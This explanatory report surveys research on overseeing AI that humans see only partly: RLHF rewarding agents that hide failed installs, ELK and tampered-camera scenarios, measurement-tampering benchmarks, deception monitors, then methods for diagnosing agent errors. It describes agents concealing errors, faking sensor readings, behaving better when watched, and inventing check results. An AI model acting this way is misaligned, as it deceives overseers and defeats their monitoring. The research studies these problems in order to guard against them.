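In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of an AI's attempts at a task and choose the better one. A program learns to predict their choices by giving each attempt a score, and the AI then trains to get high scores. Earlier theory assumed that the people see everything that happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when people see only part of it, in *When Your AIs Deceive You*.

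In their model, the AI sees the full state, while the human sees only an observation at each step, such as a line in a log. From the whole series of observations o, the human forms a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each possible course of events s. The belief covers the whole course of events because the human may care how the AI got its result. Each course of events has a true *return* G(s), the total reward it earns by the human's own standards. The human can judge only the return they expect, given what they saw:

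G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) · G(s′)

Here o is what the human observes when s happens, and the sum runs over every course of events s′ that they consider possible. If two attempts differ by d in this apparent return, the human picks the better-looking one with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−βd))

where β measures how consistent the human's choices are. Given enough comparisons, the program learns G_obs instead of G, so the AI trains to look good.

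### The missing error message, with numbers

In the main example, an agent earns 1 point for installing the drivers of a graphics chip and 10 more for installing CUDA, the software that runs programs on the chip. It loses 5 points if the CUDA installation fails, and 1 more if it hides the failure. After installing the drivers, the agent can stop, try CUDA with normal logging, or try it with a command that discards error messages. A successful installation appears in the log either way.

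If the log confirms the drivers but doesn't mention CUDA, the agent either stopped, for a return of 1, or hid a failure, for a return of −5. A human who thinks these are equally likely will value the log at −2. They correctly value an openly reported failure at −4. With β set to 1, they will prefer the hidden failure to the reported one 88% of the time, although the hidden failure has the lower return.

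The table shows each plan's average return and how good the plan looks to the human, in two versions of the problem. In the trusting version, CUDA installs successfully half the time, and when the log doesn't mention CUDA, the human assigns a 50% probability to a hidden failure. In the suspicious version, only one installation in ten works, and the human raises that probability to 90%.

| Plan after the drivers | Trusting: true | Trusting: apparent | Suspicious: true | Suspicious: apparent |
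|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, discard errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the trusting version, the best plan is to try CUDA and log any errors, but discarding the errors looks better to the human, so training favors discarding them. This changes only if the human's suspicion rises above 5/6, or about 83%. In the suspicious version, the best plan is to stop, but if the agent stops, the human assumes it is hiding something. Training therefore favors an attempt that will probably fail, because the logged failure proves that the agent hid nothing. Agents that Lang and colleagues trained on the choices of a simulated human behaved as calculated in both versions.

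### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The *overestimation error* of a course of events is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which the true return exceeds the apparent one, or zero. Averaging each error over everything a plan can lead to gives the plan's average errors. Lang and colleagues then define two ways in which a plan can compare badly with the truly best one:

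- *Deceptive inflation*: the plan has a higher average overestimation error and looks better overall.
- *Overjustification*: the plan has a lower average underestimation error and is really worse.

The trusting version produces deceptive inflation. The human overestimates each hidden failure by 3 points, and half the attempts fail, so the average overestimation error is 1.5, compared with zero for honest logging. The suspicious version produces overjustification. The underestimation error falls from 5.4 to zero, but the agent loses 3.5 points of real value to do this. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

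They proved that if each state always produces the same observation, and training selects a plan that looks better than the truly best one but isn't as good, the plan must show at least one of these faults. The reason is a simple identity:

apparent value = true value + average overestimation − average underestimation

If a plan is worth less but looks better, either the overestimation must have gone up or the underestimation must have gone down.

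"Deceptive" here describes the plan's effect and doesn't imply intent. The agent has no false beliefs about the installation, and it doesn't have to represent the human's beliefs at all.

The human lacks a fact about each installation, but training can also make their world model wrong. Suppose half of the logs without any mention of CUDA came from hidden failures before training. Once the agent hides every failure, all such logs do, and the human's 50% is the wrong base rate. If the human learned the new rate, they would value discarding errors at 3 points, its true value, and honest logging would look better. Lang and colleagues show that this holds generally. A human who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaves would judge its plans correctly on average, even without seeing anything. They call this case unrealistic, but it means knowing an agent's habits can partly make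 up for not seeing its actions.

### Allowing for the human's beliefs

If the developers know what the human believes after each observation, the learning program can use those beliefs to search for returns that explain the human's choices. Lang and colleagues show that this may still leave an *ambiguity*, the set of all changes to the returns that would leave every choice the same.

For example, a successful CUDA installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent had arranged to discard errors. Both kinds of installation are worth 11 points. If the human finds them equally likely, we can infer only their average value from the human's choices. Values of 1 for the normal installation and 21 for the one that discards errors would fit those choices just as well, and an agent trained on those values would always discard errors. The tank's gauge had the same problem, because we could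 infer only the product of gain and level from its readings.

In four small tests with a simulated human, the correction led to the best plan three times, while ordinary training never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck, because some ambiguity remained. The correction failed in the trusting version of the CUDA problem. They also proved that if there is no ambiguity, a small mistake about the human's beliefs causes only a small mistake in the inferred returns. When there is ambiguity, the correction can lead to worse behaviour than ordinary training. In one of their examples, this happens with some returns that fit the feedback perfectly.

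Because people don't form beliefs about every detail of a computer's state, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes their beliefs in terms of features that matter to them, such as whether the ball is in the robot's hand. Suppose the robot's hand is only in front of the ball, but the misleading camera angle makes an evaluator 90% sure that the robot has grasped it. If the evaluator values a grasp at 10 points, they give the attempt 9. A program that ignores the evaluator's beliefs will learn that a hand in front of a ball is worth 9 points. A program that accounts for the 90% can divide 9 by 0.9, infer that a grasp is worth 10, and give the robot nothing for an empty hand.

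This correction depends on knowing several things about the human:

- which features they care about;
- what they come to believe about those features when they watch each kind of behaviour;
- that their beliefs vary enough between attempts to show what each feature is worth.

The program also needs accurate information about whether the robot has the ball. If it wrongly assumes that the evaluator noticed the gap, it will infer that the evaluator likes gaps.

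The method could handle misunderstandings as well as missing facts. Lang and Forré include a case where the human sees all of an AI's code but misses a flaw in it. The program must account for the human's belief that the code is sound, but it doesn't need the reason for that belief. Lang and Forré concede that nobody can model a person's beliefs precisely, or even list the features a person uses. They propose a weaker requirement, called *covering*, under which the assumed model must be able to express everything in the human's model but can be richer. The internal activity of a large AI model, adapted to imitate human evaluators, might provide such a model, though this is still a theoretical proposal.

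### Asking an AI what it knows

Developers could try to get the missing information from the AI instead of working around the human's ignorance. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. A planner uses the AI to search for actions that lead to good-looking pictures. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras, and the AI may have to represent the tampering internally to predict the pictures correctly.

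The usual illustration is a diamond in a vault. A thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI's internal activity reflects the theft, but a person watching the camera still sees a diamond. The developers want to train the AI to answer "Is the diamond in the vault?", but they can reward only answers they can check.

The training could produce a *direct translator*, which reports what the AI represents, or a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person would conclude from the evidence they have. Suppose the developers label 10,000 cases correctly. Both kinds of AI get a perfect score. They give different answers only when someone has made the camera show a false picture, and then the human simulator says the diamond is there. If people were fooled in 50 of the labelled cases, the human simulator still matches all 10,000 labels but the direct translator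 matches only 9,950, so the training favours the simulator.

Friedl and colleagues turned this argument into theorems. They call an answer *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is what the AI itself considers most probable. An AI that doesn't know its wind gauge has jammed can honestly report no wind during a gale. They proved that a capable enough AI with enough information is always truthful when it is honest, so rewarding true answers looks like a good way to produce honesty. But if the evaluator makes mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that does as well as possible by the evaluator's standard will be a simulator of the evaluator. Training may also produce a simulator if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make them in some other situation.

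The theorem about perfect feedback shows that honesty is not guaranteed, but it does not show that training will fail. It also assumes that the training method has no preference between AIs that perform equally well, so it does not cover a method that examines their internal activity or happens to favour honest ones. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues worked, said that for every strategy it had considered, it could describe a case where the AI gave clearly bad answers despite knowing better. ARC left open whether such cases would arise in practice.

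Overseers can miss tampering even when they have the same data as the AI, because they don't know which signs to look for. The online post *some hacky elk ideas* points out that sensor readings after a successful theft can be identical to normal ones, but that earlier readings may have led the AI to expect the tampering. The overseers had those earlier readings too, so another camera of the same kind would not help them recognize the signs.

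### When the AI's concepts are not the human's

Christiano has also described a harder case, in which the AI understands the world using different concepts from people. For example, it might track tiny machines of a kind nobody has imagined. To answer questions honestly, it would then have to translate its concepts into human ones, which could be very complicated.

The AI can take a shortcut by using its own model to work out what the cameras would show, and then what a person would conclude from that. This requires a model of the world as the AI sees it and another as people see it, but no translation between them. Training that favours simple solutions might produce the shortcut first. If the tiny machines have altered the camera feed, the honest translation still distinguishes a real diamond from a faked picture, while the shortcut treats both as a real diamond.

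Even an honest translation loses information. If people had no concept of bacteria, the AI could tell them only that Alice is ill, and her illness would seem to come and go at random. Christiano tentatively thinks developers can accept this loss, because events people don't understand are a problem only if they have consequences people do understand, and the AI could report those consequences. He is more worried about the shortcut, though he is not certain that it is simpler than the translation.

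In this case, the overseer's world model does not contain the true explanation, like the model of the agent that never considered an offset in its gauge. Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers share the same variables, so their theorems do not cover this case. They ask what would count as an honest answer if the question refers to something missing from the AI's model.

### Benchmarks for tampered measurements

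*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) made the diamond story testable with four datasets in which several measurements are supposed to show whether an outcome occurred. In the *trusted* examples, the measurements are always right. The *untrusted* examples include *fake positives*, where every measurement is positive but the outcome did not occur. A detector has to tell these from *real positives* without seeing the true answers for untrusted examples.

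In the diamond dataset, each example is a short program with a list that starts with a diamond in it. Some lines try to protect the diamond and others try to steal it. A thief's code may remove the diamond while other lines put an equally hard rock in its place and rewrite the functions that report the vault's contents. In the dataset of program functions, one example is supposed to add two numbers but doubles the first instead. It passes both of its tests, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

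The researchers first trained language models to predict the measurements. In the table's scores for this step, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. These scores do not measure how well anyone detected tampering, which the last column describes.

| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | Predicting each measurement | Detecting fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is still there | Shine, hardness and printed name | 0.97 | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
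| Generated stories | An AI in the story makes its profit target | An auditor's three checks | 0.92 | Best method far from perfect |
| Text properties | A text meets a condition | Three features of a rewritten text | 0.84 | Best methods beat the baselines |
| Function correctness | A program is right in general | Test results | 0.77 | Simple baselines did best |

In one of the better methods, researchers trained a probe on the model's internal activity to recognise cases where the measurements disagreed, then used it to look for similar activity when all the measurements were positive. If a thief fakes the shine but forgets the hardness, the mismatch shows that something odd happened. The method relies on some tampering attempts failing and leaving such evidence behind. The text and function datasets contain no strong evidence of that kind. The method still clearly beat the simple baselines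 on the text dataset, but not on the function dataset.

Another method removed information about whether all the measurements were positive from the internal activity, because real and fake positives share it. It then trained a probe on what was left, using the trusted examples. Roger and colleagues say in one place that the best methods for the diamond dataset performed nearly as well as a probe trained on the true answers, but in another that none did. The examples were also artificial, since the researchers wrote the diamond tampering by hand, and GPT-4 decided both what the auditor in the stories would find and whether the profit was real.

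### What later work has added

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained detectors to flag test cases in which a model's internal activity differed substantially from its activity in training. The detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked for every model and task. The researchers think such detectors may be useful in low-stakes settings but are not ready for high-stakes ones.

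Two results from 2026 suggest that developers may often not need to look inside a model. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief about an event from many of its answers and choices, then uses that belief to predict its other responses. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of that predictive power, but weaker models' stated probabilities were much less informative. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) concludes that they mostly do not.

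These findings are encouraging about everyday honesty but less relevant to the vault, where the worry is that training has rewarded the AI for giving the answer a human would give. The experiments with false tool replies also had an exception, in which probes detected that a calculation was false even when the model passed it on to the user.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a model learns from evaluators of varying quality, with information about how good each one is. Developers then ask it to behave as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. Because no ideal evaluator took part in the training, the model has to extrapolate. It could extrapolate to the truth, or only to what a more careful person would conclude from the same misleading evidence.

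In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that methods based on human beliefs require someone to specify those beliefs in advance, which is impractical for open-ended tasks. They add a monitor that reads the full record of what the agent did, whereas the ordinary evaluator sees mainly the outcome. The monitor reports any deception it finds, or reports that it found none. A separate verifier checks the report, rewards the monitor if the report is correct, and penalises the agent for any confirmed deception. The monitor and the agent train together, so the monitor can adapt as the agent finds new ways to deceive.

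In Li and colleagues' scoring rule, the monitor gets c points for correctly exposing deception, 0 for correctly reporting none, and −c for anything else. When the agent was honest, the correct report scores c points more than a false accusation. If the verifier's average score for each report is off by less than c/2, the correct report still scores higher on average. Li and colleagues proved that in this case, if the penalty is larger than what the agent gains from deception, the only stable outcome is an honest agent and an accurate monitor.

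The tests used language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The method reduced deception in role-playing tasks by 26.0% more than the best alternative. Success without deception was 15.3% higher than the best alternative on a search task and 39.8% higher on a shopping task. The gains persisted when the monitor was weaker than the agent.

The condition on the verifier matters most when the overseer's problem is a misunderstanding. Random errors can average out, but a verifier that doesn't understand a flaw will reject every correct report of it. Its error is far above c/2, and the monitor learns not to mention the flaw. Having a full record also didn't help the monitor that accepted Mythos 5's account of its surroundings.

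### Which tools help with which blind spot

Full records can supply a missing fact, but they can be a burden to read. In another example from Lang and colleagues, the agent can install an additional package, and the normal log records only errors. If the log is empty, the agent either succeeded or never tried. A human who is 90% sure that it succeeded will train an agent that never tries. Detailed logging would show which happened, but the human finds it annoying to read, which lowers the average gain from trying from 2 points to 1.5. A single line confirming success would be better than either an empty log or a detailed one. Lang and colleagues also suggest combining many easy evaluations of partial records with a few more demanding evaluations of full ones.

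More records can also help an overseer who misunderstands, if they show the outcome directly. A manager who can't read code won't find the flaw in the function that doubles its first number, however often they look at it. But they don't need to find it in the code if someone runs the function on 1 and 2 and shows them that the answer is 2.

Evaluators sometimes have to rate an AI's advice before its outcome is known. *RLHS* (2025) proposes showing them simulated consequences of the advice first. This helps people who have the facts but cannot foresee what will follow from them. However, the simulator then has to be right about consequences that the evaluator can't check.

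| Tool | If the overseer lacks a fact | If the overseer misunderstands |
|---|---|---|
| Full logs, more cameras | Helps if the agent can't alter them | Helps only if they show the outcome itself |
| Depth lines and other aids to reading the evidence | Helps if the aid adds the fact | Helps if the aid is accurate |
| Simulated consequences | Helps only if the simulator has the fact | Helps if the simulator is right |
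| Model of the overseer's beliefs | Corrects what the AI learns, if the model is good | The same |
| Monitor with full record, and verifier | Helps | Helps only if the verifier understands |
| Tampering detector | Raises suspicion without supplying the fact | The same |
| AI that honestly reports what it knows | Helps | Helps if its concepts translate |

An AI that reliably reported what it knows would be the most useful of these, but no current training method guarantees one. A model of the overseer's beliefs corrects only the training, so an evaluator who thinks the robot is holding the ball will still approve the robot for use, even if the training program has correctly inferred that the robot's hand is empty.

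## Tests that tell the two errors apart

As with overseers, the right repair for an agent depends on which error it made, but records of its actions may not show which. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Dual-Frontier* for agents that use a learned world model to choose actions.

Suppose a delivery robot plans only one corridor ahead. Its world model predicts that the left corridor is quicker, so it goes left and arrives late. If the right corridor is actually quicker, the error is in the model, because the robot would have gone right with a correct one. If the right corridor is slower but leads to a lift that saves time later, the error is in the planning, because a robot that plans one corridor ahead would have ignored the lift even with a correct model. Records of a thousand trips down the left corridor fit both explanations, because they contain nothing about the right corridor.

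Zhu and colleagues built 400 pairs of simulated cases like this. The two cases in a pair had the same records and differed only in an action the agent had never tried. From the records alone, the researchers identified the cause 50.25% of the time, about as often as by guessing. With evidence about the untried action, they were right every time.

### The two-by-two experiment

Finding the cause usually requires changing something and running the agent again. Zhu and colleagues define the world model's share of a loss as how much better the agent does when the true model replaces the learned one and the planning method stays the same. One can also correct the agent's view of its present situation with either model, which gives four versions of the same run.

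| | Agent keeps its own rules | Agent gets the true rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent keeps its own view of the situation** | The original failure | Corrects world-model errors only |
| **Agent gets the true facts** | Corrects state errors only | Corrects both |

"Rules" here means everything in the world model, including beliefs about sensors. The robot collisions described at the start of this report would give different results.

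| What prevents the collision | Example | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| The facts, but not the rules | A sound camera reported a shut door as open | State error |
| The rules, but not the facts | The robot knew the floor was wet but expected to stop within one metre | World-model error |
| Either | The robot trusted a camera with a scratched lens | World-model error that caused a state error |
| Only both together | The robot thought a wet floor was dry, and did not know that water doubles its stopping distance | Two separate errors |
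| Neither, even together | The robot knew the risk and drove on | Wrong goal, careless conduct or lack of skill |

The scratched lens shows why testing only the facts is risky. If engineers tell the robot that the door is shut, it stops, and they may conclude that it had only a state error. But the robot will still misjudge the next door. If they instead tell it how accurate the camera really is, it becomes less sure that the door is open and also stops, even though it still doesn't know that the door is shut.

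Two unrelated errors can also cause a failure that correcting either one would prevent. A robot that leaves a half-metre margin can tolerate a half-metre mistake about where the wall is or about how far it slides, but not both. To tell this case from the scratched lens, engineers can check whether giving the robot the true rule also changes what it believes about the situation.

If an agent still fails after both corrections, that doesn't prove its goal is wrong. The agent may have disbelieved the new information or never used it. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Qian and colleagues in which agents made no better decisions when they had access to a perfect simulator of their surroundings. The agents often failed to consult the simulator when it would have helped, or misused its answers.

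Correcting only one of the errors can cause a failure. Suppose a robot approaching a wall mistakes a wet floor for a dry one, and also assumes it needs two metres to stop on any floor. It stops in time because a wet floor does require two metres. If engineers correct only its stopping distance for dry floors, to one metre, it brakes later and hits the wall. Zhu and colleagues allow for this by letting the world model's share of a loss be negative.

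Language models' behavior varies from run to run, so each version of the test needs many runs. If an agent fails in 60 of 100 runs unaided, 20 when given the facts, 55 when given the rules and 15 when given both, then false beliefs about the situation contributed to most of its failures, and something else must explain the 15 that remain when it has both.

### What the added information gives away

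The experiment assumes that engineers can supply facts without supplying rules, which is difficult with an agent that understands language. If they tell a robot that the floor is wet, it may infer that wetness matters and brake early, even if it didn't know that water affects braking. Likewise, a reminder that water doubles the stopping distance suggests that there is water nearby. Engineers can reduce the problem by placing the important fact in a full description of the corridor, or the important rule in a long list of rules.

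A correction may also lead the agent to infer that somebody is watching. In peralice's experiment, a line about a benchmark made Claude Fable 5.2 cheat less, even though the line corrected no mistake about the programming problem. If a message containing true facts had the same effect, a model with a bad goal would look like one with a false belief. A control message of similar length and tone, containing true but irrelevant facts, would show how much the interruption itself matters. It also helps to put corrections where the agent expects to find information, as Anthropic did when it edited tool outputs in its resampling experiments.

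### Puzzles that models misread

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, carried out part of this design with visual puzzles like those in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). The solver studies a few pairs of pictures, works out the rule that turns the first picture in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new picture. Wang and colleagues suspected that AI models scored low because they misread the pictures, whereas researchers had commonly blamed poor reasoning.

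One test split the task into two stages. A model first described each picture separately, so that it could not compare pictures and hint at the rule. A model then solved the puzzle using both the pictures and the descriptions. Even when the same model did both jobs, it solved more puzzles than it did without the split.

| Puzzle set | Model | Pictures only | With its own descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
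| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.05% | 20.13% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62% | 73% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 34.5% |

Better descriptions helped much more. On ACRE, the weaker model, LLaVA-1.5, scored 82.5% when GPT-4o described the pictures for it, compared with 93% for GPT-4o by itself. LLaVA-1.5 could therefore do most of the reasoning once it had good descriptions of the pictures.

The researchers also read the models' reasoning on a sample of puzzles and attributed each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. By this count, perception caused about 80% of the failures. In the runs without descriptions, it caused 103 of 120.

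This way of counting is biased towards attributing failures to perception, because a model's reasoning isn't fairly tested when it misreads the pictures. In the Mini-ARC sample, descriptions reduced perception errors from 39 to 24, but reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13. Some puzzles evidently posed both problems, and the reasoning errors showed up only once the perception errors were removed.

In these puzzles, a misreading can also lead to a false rule. On Mini-ARC, 38 of the 39 perception errors involved the example pictures, from which the model had to infer the rule. Telling the model the rule might have fixed many of the same failures, but the study did not try this. Asking for descriptions also directed the model's attention to objects, colours and shapes, which may have hinted at what mattered. Both models are now old, so the 80% is more useful as evidence that the method works than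 as an estimate for current systems.

### Beliefs, simulated consequences or both

Kumar and colleagues came closer to the full two-by-two table. Their agents played three text games, which involved household chores, school science experiments, and moving around a grid with a limited view. The agents had one of two aids, both or neither. The first was a program that tracked where the agent had looked and, when the agent queried it about an object, gave the probability that the object was in each remaining place. The second checked each action before the agent took it and rejected those that would not work.

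Every agent did better with both aids than with neither, and usually better than with either aid alone. Sometimes the effect of one aid depended on the other. In the science game, the action checker alone did not help one version of the Qwen3 agent, but it did help once the agent could also ask about locations. In the grid game, the checker made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely attempted impossible actions, but information about locations helped it substantially.

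Neither aid isolated one kind of error, though. The action checker predicted only whether an action would work, so it was a limited substitute for the true rules. It also gave agents facts about the present situation when it explained why an action would fail, for example because their hands were full.

The location program also revealed some of the game's rules. In one household task, Sonnet 4.6 had to heat an egg and put it in the bin, where the egg already was. With only the action checker, the agent used all 30 of its actions searching elsewhere, including places where the game never puts eggs. With the location program as well, it requested a list of places where the egg could be and eventually looked in the bin. The list was based on the game's rules about where eggs can start, which belong to the world model, rather than on any observation of the egg.

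The same leak complicates another of the paper's comparisons. Kumar and colleagues tested a version of the location program that reported only what the agent had already seen. This helped in some cases, but the full version was consistently better, and they conclude that agents benefit from knowing what remains possible. The full version mainly adds the base rates for where objects start, which count here as rules, so the comparison may measure the value of better rules as much as better facts.

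When the researchers made some hiding places much more likely than others, agents that received the probabilities finished about as many tasks as agents that received only the list of possible places, but finished sooner.

### Agents that lose track of where they are

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, improved agents' results by changing what the agents' tools report. They first identified the earliest step that went wrong in each of 142 failed runs. In a simulated file system, 23% of GPT-4.1's failures and 29% of GPT-4.1 mini's occurred because the agent was wrong about which folder it was in and so ran commands in the wrong place.

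The researchers changed the command for moving between folders so that its reply confirmed the new location and listed its contents. Failures of this kind by GPT-4.1 fell from 3 to 1 in 30 tasks. State errors should become less frequent when the model has the facts, as happened here, but the numbers are very small and the researchers made several other changes at the same time.

In a task with medical records, GPT-4.1 failed to find the information it needed in 10 of 30 cases, often because the tool returned only part of a patient's history by default and the agent assumed it was complete. This false belief about the tool belongs to the observation model. When the tool began to report how many records existed and how many the agent had retrieved, the 10 failures disappeared. These counts described only one patient, but they were enough to correct the agent's mistake about the tool, at least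 while the tool reported them. As with the puzzles, the repair exposed another obstacle, and four runs now failed because the agent gathered more text than its limit allowed.

Song and colleagues also found that agents sometimes failed despite having correct beliefs. Agents handling airline bookings broke rules about which tickets passengers could change, although the rules were in their instructions. The same models applied those rules correctly when given them in isolation. The researchers attribute these failures to distraction by the other text the agents had to process. Repeating the rules would only add to that text.

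### Patterns in prediction errors

All these tests require somebody who knows the true facts or rules. When nobody does, an agent's prediction errors can still provide clues. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, had trained agents predict their next 16 observations at every step and then compared the predictions with what happened:

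error = (1/16) · Σ |predicted observation − actual observation|

In one simulation, gravity increased by 50% while a two-legged figure was walking. The figure fell to its knees, and prediction errors appeared in many of its measurements. In another, a change in gearing made a robot arm's elbow turn three times as far as before. The largest prediction error was in the elbow's speed of rotation. The ball in the robot's hand and the sensors in its fingertips also behaved unexpectedly, but other parts of the arm showed little change.

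Domberg and Schildbach conclude that global changes tend to cause small errors across many measurements, while local changes cause concentrated errors. Averaging the errors can hide this difference. If one of a robot's 20 measurements is wrong by 2 units and the rest are right, the average error is 0.1, the same as if all 20 were wrong by 0.1.

The pattern helps locate a fault but doesn't separate world-model errors from state errors. Gravity and the elbow's gearing are both rules, and the agents' world models were wrong about both. How long the errors last is more informative. When the researchers hit a flying drone with a broomstick, the prediction error rose sharply, then returned to its earlier level once the drone steadied itself. The drone had not foreseen the hit, but its rules for flight still worked. Its predictions of vertical speed, by contrast, were off throughout the flight,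 probably because the real drone climbed more slowly than the simulated one used in training.

Even a lasting error can come from a fact about the present situation, such as a parcel stuck to the drone that would disturb its predictions until somebody removed it. Some errors also don't affect predictions. The agent that was wrong about both its gauge and the level in its tank still predicted every reading correctly. Domberg and Schildbach themselves warn that a prediction error does not show what caused it.

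### Whether the mistake returns

World-model errors carry over from one situation to the next, so engineers can also create new situations and see whether the mistake returns. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) automated this for language-model agents. A language model explains why a run failed, and the system then builds *sibling* tasks that keep the suspected cause and change other details. For example, if an agent analyses a spreadsheet but stops before saving its report, a sibling task might require it to query a database and save the result.

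Huang and colleagues tested 119 explanations in this way. Of these, 25 had fewer than three siblings, which the researchers considered too few to judge. Of the other 94 errors, 48 appeared in none of the siblings, 26 in some but fewer than two-thirds, and 20 in at least two-thirds. The researchers attribute only those 20 to the agent's general behaviour.

That standard is easier to meet than it sounds, because the error only has to appear once in several attempts at a sibling. If an error occurs in 30% of runs and the agent makes three independent attempts at each of three siblings, the error has about a 66% chance of appearing at least once in any given sibling, and about a 73% chance of appearing in at least two of the three.

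An error that recurs may also come from a bad habit rather than a false rule. An agent that repeatedly leaves its report unsaved may believe that the software saves everything automatically, or it may stop too early. To find out which, engineers could tell it that the software doesn't save automatically and run the siblings again. An error that doesn't recur is also ambiguous, because the siblings may have left out its real cause.

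The new sibling tasks can be faulty too. In 565 of 1,451 attempts to build one, a reviewing model found a shortcut that would earn credit without the intended work. Without that review, an agent could pass a sibling task even though the original problem remained.

### Evidence the agent already had

Another test is to search the record of a failed run for evidence that the agent was wrong. If there was none, the agent may have had no way of knowing better. If the record does contain such evidence, the next question is why the agent did not use it.

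Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, did this for 95 failed runs, most of them by teams of agents that answer questions. In 68 runs (72%), evidence contradicting the error appeared before the final failure. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 runs. In 41, an agent received it but never mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. For example, one agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

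In 42% of runs, an agent made a wrong decision despite having enough information. In 26%, an agent made something up, such as a fact or the result of a check it had never done. In 11%, an agent misread or dropped an observation. Most of these failures therefore did not begin with a misleading reading, though an invented fact becomes a false belief about the situation if other agents accept it.

In 29 runs, someone or something flagged an error, but no response completely removed the false belief or faulty plan behind it. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so they got stuck again in a slightly different way.

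The study included only failures, so the 72% does not show that agents usually ignore contrary evidence. Runs in which an agent noticed the evidence and recovered would mostly have succeeded and been left out. A language model did the annotation, and no human checked the categories. In 59% of the runs where human annotators had marked the decisive mistake, the model placed the origin of the error within one step of it. Some of the difference is expected, because the decisive mistake can come later than the origin.

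### Small errors that matter and large ones that do not

Even if engineers find an error in an agent's world model, that error may not have caused the failure. Zhu and colleagues give two examples that show why engineers cannot tell whether it did from the size of the error.

In the first example, an agent chooses between two routes. Route A succeeds 50% of the time and route B 49%. The agent's model has the correct rate for A but puts B at 51%. This error of two percentage points reverses the ranking, so the agent takes the worse route. Zhu and colleagues show that an error of any size can do this if the options are close enough.

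The loss from one such choice is small, but errors can add up over a long plan. Suppose that at each step the model's probabilities for what happens next are wrong by at most ε, and that each step earns between 0 and R points. The model's estimate of what a plan of H steps will earn can then be wrong by at most

R · ε · H(H − 1) / 2

If ε is 0.01 and R is 1, the limit is 0.45 points out of a possible 10 for a plan of 10 steps, and 49.5 out of a possible 100 for a plan of 100 steps.

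In the other example, a robot's model correctly predicts whether each route will deliver a parcel, but always wrongly predicts that a lamp will be on. The model therefore never predicts the complete next state correctly. If the reward depends only on the parcel, this error does no harm, because the model still gives the right value for every plan.

The two-by-two experiment handles both cases because it measures whether a correction changes the outcome. Zhu and colleagues propose a related rule for agents in use, under which an agent changes its plan based on the world model's prediction only if the predicted gain exceeds the possible error in that prediction. Across 11,520 decisions in small simulated worlds, the rule reduced harmful uses of the model from 5.10% to 0.30%.

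### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* reports that the operator behind the wheel was looking down towards where she had left her phone.

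*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reports that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the end, so its sensors had not missed her. But it never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019), from Streetsblog California, reports that the software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. By the time the software determined that a collision was imminent, the car could no longer brake safely.

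Each wrong label was a state error. The NTSB also found a gap in the software's world model, which "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Fortune, 2019). In the NTSB's account, the system failed to classify Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, so its false rule about where people cross helped cause its false belief about what was in the road. The changing labels then prevented the system from predicting where she was going.

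Uber later ran heavily revised software on the sensor data from the crash. The company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. With so many changes, this replay resembles the version of the two-by-two experiment in which the agent gets both corrections, so it doesn't show whether either correction alone would have been enough. To find out, engineers would have to run the old software on the same data twice, once with Herzberg labelled as a pedestrian throughout, and once with the software's own labels but with a rule that people may cross anywhere.

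## Whether training and runtime fixes need to differ

Finding out which error an agent made is worth the work only if the two errors need different repairs. In clear cases they do. The robot that skidded on the wet floor needed the true braking distance, not a better camera. But a robot that slows down whenever it is unsure will avoid some collisions from both kinds of error, even if nobody knows which of its beliefs was wrong.

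### Two kinds of worst case

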